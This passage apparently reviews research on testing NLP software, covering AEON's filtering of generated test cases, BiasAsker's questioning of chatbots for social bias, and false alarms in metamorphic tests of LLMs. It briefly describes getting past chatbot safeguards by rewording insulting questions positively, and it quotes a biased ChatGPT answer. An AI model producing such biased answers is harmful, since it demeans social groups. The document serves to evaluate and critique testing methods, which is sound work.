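Huang and colleagues then used both scores with their thresholds to select tests:

| | All rated tests | Tests that AEON kept |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating for same meaning (1–5) | 2.63 | 3.36 |
| Average rating for naturalness (1–5) | 2.92 | 3.31 |
| False alarms | 44.0% | 26.2% |

This is a useful improvement, but more than a quarter of the remaining reports were still false. The average rating for meaning also stayed well below 4, the pass mark Morris and colleagues set in 2020.

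The paper doesn't report how many tests AEON kept, so we can't tell how many genuine errors it discarded. The 500 rated tests contained about 280 genuine errors. If AEON kept 250 tests, about 185 were genuine errors and it discarded about 95 others. If it kept only 100, about 74 were genuine and it discarded about 206. A developer with little time for checking reports might accept either loss, but one who wants to find as many faults as possible would not accept the second.

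The 26.2% may also be too optimistic for new tests. Huang and colleagues needed human judgements to set the thresholds, and the only ones they describe are those on the 500 tests, so they seem to have tuned and evaluated AEON on the same cases. They argue that the weights in the two formulas will carry over to other data because one setting worked on all five datasets. But this is weak evidence if they used all five to choose that setting.

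The effect on the rankings is probably small, since there are only three weights to choose and performance stayed about the same over a range of values. The effect on the filtering result could be larger, because that result depends on exactly where the thresholds fall, and Huang and colleagues had only 100 or 200 rated tests for each task.

### Retraining

Huang and colleagues also retrained BERT on film reviews, adding generated tests that AEON had ranked highly to the training data. The resulting models were more accurate and more robust (harder to fool with an attack). Morris and colleagues had similarly found that retraining on a small, strictly checked set of examples did more for accuracy than retraining on a large unchecked one. However, film reviews are a favourable case for AEON, because SemEval ranks them much better than it ranks Quora questions.

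The accuracy result is better evidence than the robustness result that AEON's selection helped. Robustness was measured with PWWS, an attack that often picks a synonym for the wrong sense of a word. In Dyrmishi and colleagues' survey, people gave reviews altered by PWWS their original label only 74.8% of the time. When an edit reverses a review's verdict, a model that keeps its old answer counts as robust even though it is wrong. Accuracy was measured on ordinary reviews, so it doesn't have this problem.

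## Did AEON prepare the way for BiasAsker and tests of large language models?

There is little evidence that AEON directly influenced BiasAsker. *BiasAsker* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) cites AEON once and does not use its scores, although the two projects share three authors and some general ideas. AEON was built for classifiers, but the problem it addressed persists in tests of large language models (LLMs), where faulty inputs still cause many false alarms.

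### People, ideas and one citation

Wenxuan Wang, Pinjia He and Michael Lyu worked on both AEON and BiasAsker. Both methods are black-box, so they need no access to the internals of the software under test, and both use embeddings to measure text similarity.

Wan and colleagues cite AEON in their review of related work as one of four papers on the robustness of NLP software. Two of the others cover the translation tests known as pathological invariance and Purity, and the last presents MTTM, a tool from Lyu's group for testing content moderation software. Wan and colleagues credit four of their five similarity measures to other researchers. They give no source for the fifth, which compares short runs of words by their embeddings. This measure resembles AEON's windows, but the technique is too common for that to show that they took it from AEON.

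According to Wang's doctoral thesis, *Testing and Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2024), which Lyu supervised, Yuxuan Wan generated BiasAsker's test cases, and Wang did the other experiments and wrote the paper. AEON checks the quality of test cases, so it would have been most relevant to Wan's part of the work, but Wan did not co-author AEON. AEON is not among the six LLM testing methods in the thesis, but this is weak evidence about its influence, because the thesis covers only work that Wang led or co-led, and Jen-tse Huang was AEON's first author.

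MTTM is closer to AEON. Five of AEON's six authors worked on it, and it is a metamorphic test that alters a toxic sentence without changing its meaning, then checks whether the moderation software still flags it. It therefore assumes that the edit leaves the right answer unchanged, which is what AEON was designed to check. In his chapter on MTTM, Wang asks whether the generated tests are toxic and realistic, which is close to asking whether they have the right label and natural wording. The ideas carry over from AEON, but that isn't evidence that MTTM used AEON's scores.

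### How BiasAsker works

BiasAsker combines social groups with properties that people attribute to them, turns the combinations into questions, and classifies a chatbot's answers. Wan and colleagues took 841 groups from three datasets and sorted them under 11 attributes, such as age, gender and race. They took the properties from one of these datasets, in which annotators had written out the stereotypes implied by social media posts. They removed the subject of each statement, leaving a property such as "are poor".

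This produced 8,110 properties, but the researchers marked 3,089 of them, including "are ok", as "Discard". That leaves 5,021, the number Wang gives in his thesis. The experiments used far fewer. The published question counts fit 35 groups and 84 properties for the six systems that a program could query, and 17 groups and 15 properties for the four systems, including ChatGPT, that the researchers had to question by hand.

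Chatbots often have safeguards against insulting questions, so the researchers also wrote an opposite for each negative property. Microsoft's chatbot Xiaobing showed no bias when asked which group "is more stupid", but it did when asked which "is smarter".

The questions look for two kinds of bias:

- Absolute bias means that the chatbot openly ranks one group above another. BiasAsker asks whether it agrees that group A is smarter than group B, which of the two is smart, or why A is smarter than B.
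- Relative bias means that the chatbot treats groups differently when the questions concern one group at a time. A group's preference rate is the share of questions about it that get a favourable answer, and relative bias is the variance of these rates across groups.

For n groups with preference rates p₁, …, pₙ and mean p̄, the variance is

B = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − p̄)².

In one example, ChatGPT agreed in one answer out of three that short people are smart, explaining that they "have to use their brains more to compensate for their shorter stature". It never agreed that tall people are smart. The preference rates are 1/3 and 0, so B = 1/36, or about 0.028.

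BiasAsker classifies an answer to a yes-or-no question by comparing it with a list of 64 expressions of agreement, such as "I agree" and "of course", and a list of negative expressions. The answer counts as agreement if it matches an expression in the first list and none in the second. When the chatbot has to choose between two groups, an answer counts as biased if it names exactly one of them. An answer to a "why" question counts as biased if it contains an expression such as "because" or "due to".

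### Results for ten systems

Wan and colleagues tested eight commercial systems and two research models. On average, about 20% of the questions about absolute bias triggered it. Jovi, the assistant on Vivo phones, had the highest rate, at 32.8%. GPT-3's rate was 25.0% and ChatGPT's only 2.7%, but the two were asked different sets of questions, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

The highest rates also appear to contain an arithmetical error. Jovi's overall rate is higher than its rate for any single attribute, which is impossible if both describe the same answers. The rates for single attributes correspond to whole numbers of answers out of a total of 1,508, whereas the paper lists 780 questions. The overall rates for three phone assistants match the smaller total, but ChatGPT's matches the larger one:

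| System | Biased answers implied | Published rate | Out of 1,508 | Out of 780 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jovi (Vivo) | 256 | 32.82% | 17.0% | 32.8% |
| Breeno (OPPO) | 250 | 32.05% | 16.6% | 32.1% |
| XiaoAi (Xiaomi) | 203 | 26.03% | 13.5% | 26.0% |
| ChatGPT | 41 | 2.72% | 2.7% | 5.3% |

The larger total may come from counting a property once for each of its category labels, since many properties have several. If so, the rates out of 1,508 are better, GPT-3's 25.0% becomes the highest rate, and the average falls to about 15%. ChatGPT has the lowest rate with either total.

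It did less well on relative bias, averaging 0.85 (after multiplication by 100) compared with 0.32 for GPT-3. It tended to favour groups that other systems favoured less, such as old people and transgender people. Wan and colleagues suggest that its training may have aimed to avoid common biases. With only two or three groups per attribute, however, part of the variance could be due to chance.

### Checking the answer instead of the test

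AEON evaluates a test before anyone trusts the result, whereas BiasAsker evaluates the chatbot's answer. Its designers had good reason to concentrate on answers, because a chatbot may agree, refuse, change the subject or hedge, while a classifier returns a label. Wan and colleagues call evaluating the answers "the only vulnerable part" of BiasAsker, because fixed rules produce the questions and the team had revised the program through four versions.

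In a check of this step on 2,600 answers, half of which two of the co-authors had judged biased, BiasAsker classified 93% correctly. Such a balanced sample can make BiasAsker's reports of bias look too reliable if most real answers are unbiased. For example, if 20% of answers are biased and BiasAsker misjudges 7% of each class, then out of 1,000 answers it reports 186 of the 200 biased ones and 56 of the 800 unbiased ones, so about 77% of its 242 reports are correct.

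The true error rate must differ between systems. If BiasAsker misjudged 7% of ChatGPT's unbiased answers, it would have reported at least 7% of all of ChatGPT's answers as biased, but it reported fewer. The paper gives no separate error rates for biased and unbiased answers or for each chatbot.

The co-authors also labelled the answers by BiasAsker's own criteria, so the 93% measures how well the program applies those criteria, not whether they identify bias. For example, BiasAsker would count a chatbot's answer as biased if it agreed that middle-aged people are richer than young people, even though this may be true on average. Such cases seem most likely for age, which accounted for 30 of ChatGPT's 41 biased answers.

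AEON could not have caught this kind of false alarm, because BiasAsker has no pair of texts for the meaning score to compare. The naturalness score would have been easier to apply. Templates such as "Why Group A is smarter than Group B?" are ungrammatical, and a chatbot might respond differently to a correctly worded question.

### False alarms in tests of LLMs

In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025), Cho, Ruberto and Terragni examined how often such tests are wrong. They collected 191 metamorphic relations from 44 papers, including some from MTTM. They used 36 of these relations in about 561,000 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2. The tasks were question answering, natural language inference, sentiment analysis and identifying how two things named in a text are related. The models violated the expected relation in 18% of tests on average,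 and GPT-4 did so in 14%.

The researchers inspected 967 violations and judged 62% to be real errors. They had drawn equal numbers from every combination of model, task and relation, so the share among all violations could differ. The most common cause of false alarms was faulty changes to the input. Some altered the text too much for the answer to stay the same, and others altered it too little when the answer was supposed to change. Comparing outputs also caused false alarms, for instance when the program did not match two answers that both meant "unknown".

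Cho and colleagues cite AEON in explaining why they used an LLM, Hermes 2, to make the more complex changes, which covered 21 of the 36 relations. They argue that LLMs consistently write grammatical text, whereas text from other methods would have to be checked for grammar and sense. But a grammatical change may not have the intended effect on meaning, and the LLM's text was not always readable. In one test that called for a misspelling, "What is the capital of Chile?" became "What is the apitpul of Chile?" Hermes 2 apparently wrote this, since the researchers don't list misspelling among the changes they made with ordinary code.

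Rerunning failed tests does not reliably filter out false alarms caused by faulty inputs. LLMs can give different answers to the same question, so the researchers ran every failed test nine more times. Among the inspected cases, 46% of these false alarms recurred in all ten runs, compared with 21% of the real errors. A tester who kept only the most repeatable failures would therefore tend to discard a larger share of the real errors than of the false alarms.

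Cho and colleagues consider their false-alarm rate of 38% comparable with those in 15 earlier studies of NLP software. This is true of the eight translation studies, where rates reached 57%, but Cho and colleagues did not test translation. Among the seven studies of other tasks, one reported a rate as high as 38%, and the rest reported 20% or less. Cho and colleagues' sampling may explain part of the difference, because it gave unreliable relations as much weight as reliable ones.

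The models are also old by late 2026 standards. The GPT-4 version dates from November 2023, and the other two models from 2024. Newer models probably make fewer real errors, but this could make it more important to check the tests. Suppose 1,000 tests produce 100 real errors and 60 false alarms, so 62.5% of reports are real. If a better model makes only 20 real errors and the same faulty tests cause 60 false alarms, the share falls to 25%. Better models can also write better tests, so the outcome depends on whether the tests or the models being tested improve faster.

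### A newer filter for meaning and naturalness

Xingcheng Chen and co-workers paired the same two kinds of check as AEON in their study *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (August 2026). They tested small language models trained to classify film reviews, news and software issue reports. Their program finds a word that strongly influences the model's answer. An LLM then removes or weakens that word, or inserts a misleading one elsewhere.

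The filter accepts a changed text x′ if it passes two tests against the original x:

- Each text must entail the other. A separate model estimates the probability of entailment in both directions, and the lower estimate must exceed 0.08.
- The logarithm of perplexity(x′) / perplexity(x) must not exceed 0.3, so perplexity may rise by about 35% at most.

These measures address two of AEON's weaknesses. The entailment test can catch a change that reverses a sentence's meaning, even when the old and new words have similar embeddings. The second test measures the change in perplexity, so it does not penalise a text for an unusual name that was already in the original. The researchers cite AEON as earlier work on checking generated tests, but they don't say that their filter derives from it, and they did not compare the two.

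The filter removed most apparent successes in some settings. When the program deleted influential words from film reviews, 17.57% of the changed texts altered the DistilBERT model's answer, but only 1.71% both altered the answer and passed the filter.

People then judged a sample of the tests. Of those that passed the entailment check, 94.7% kept the correct label, and of those that passed the perplexity check, 76.0% were fluent. Each figure is for one check alone. Based on the published counts, 82.5% of the rated tests kept their label and 70.0% were fluent before any filtering, so the checks raised these rates by about 12 and 6 points. The entailment check also discarded good tests, as people thought 66 of the 108 it rejected had the right label.

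Its threshold of 0.08 is lenient. One of the paper's examples turns "It provides a fresh perspective" into "It provides a fresh, albeit terrible, perspective". This scores 0.65 for entailment and 0.25 for the change in perplexity, so it passes both checks. Yet many readers would no longer call the sentence positive.

How well the filter works depends on how the tests were made. When the program inserted words at random, the filter accepted 31.4% of the sampled tests, but people judged only 8.6% valid, so at most about a quarter of the accepted tests were valid. When an LLM removed or weakened a word, the filter accepted 80.6% and people judged 74.1% valid, a much smaller gap. People judged 95.5% of these LLM-written tests fluent and 89.8% correctly labelled, so errors in meaning were more common than awkward wording. Inserting misleading words was harder, even for an LLM, and people judged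 77.0% of those tests fluent and 78.1% correctly labelled.

### Current practice

Testers now often use LLMs to write tests. In *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reviewed 93 studies from before May 2026, 34 of which used LLMs to help with metamorphic testing. Some of the newer bias tests also use LLMs to judge the answers, while BiasAsker used lists of expressions.

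Zheng and colleagues warn that automation may replace the shortage of tests with a "validity bottleneck". An LLM can propose a relation that sounds plausible but is wrong. Even a sensible relation can fail in particular cases, because a paraphrase sometimes justifies a different answer. They recommend expert review, checks against specifications and cross-checking by several models. Elsewhere in the survey, they say the LLM-written changes in Cho and colleagues' tool produce semantically valid tests, which is hard to reconcile with the false alarms Cho and colleagues found.

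Results from other kinds of software are mixed. One study in the survey found that many publicly shared code edits meant to preserve a program's behaviour changed it. In another, reasoning LLMs produced follow-up tests for data centres, autonomous vehicles and automata that were correct more than 99% of the time. Those fields have more precise rules than ordinary language, so the same accuracy may be harder to reach with film reviews or questions to a chatbot. Researchers also lack a standard way to measure false positives, and Zheng and colleagues want them to develop one.
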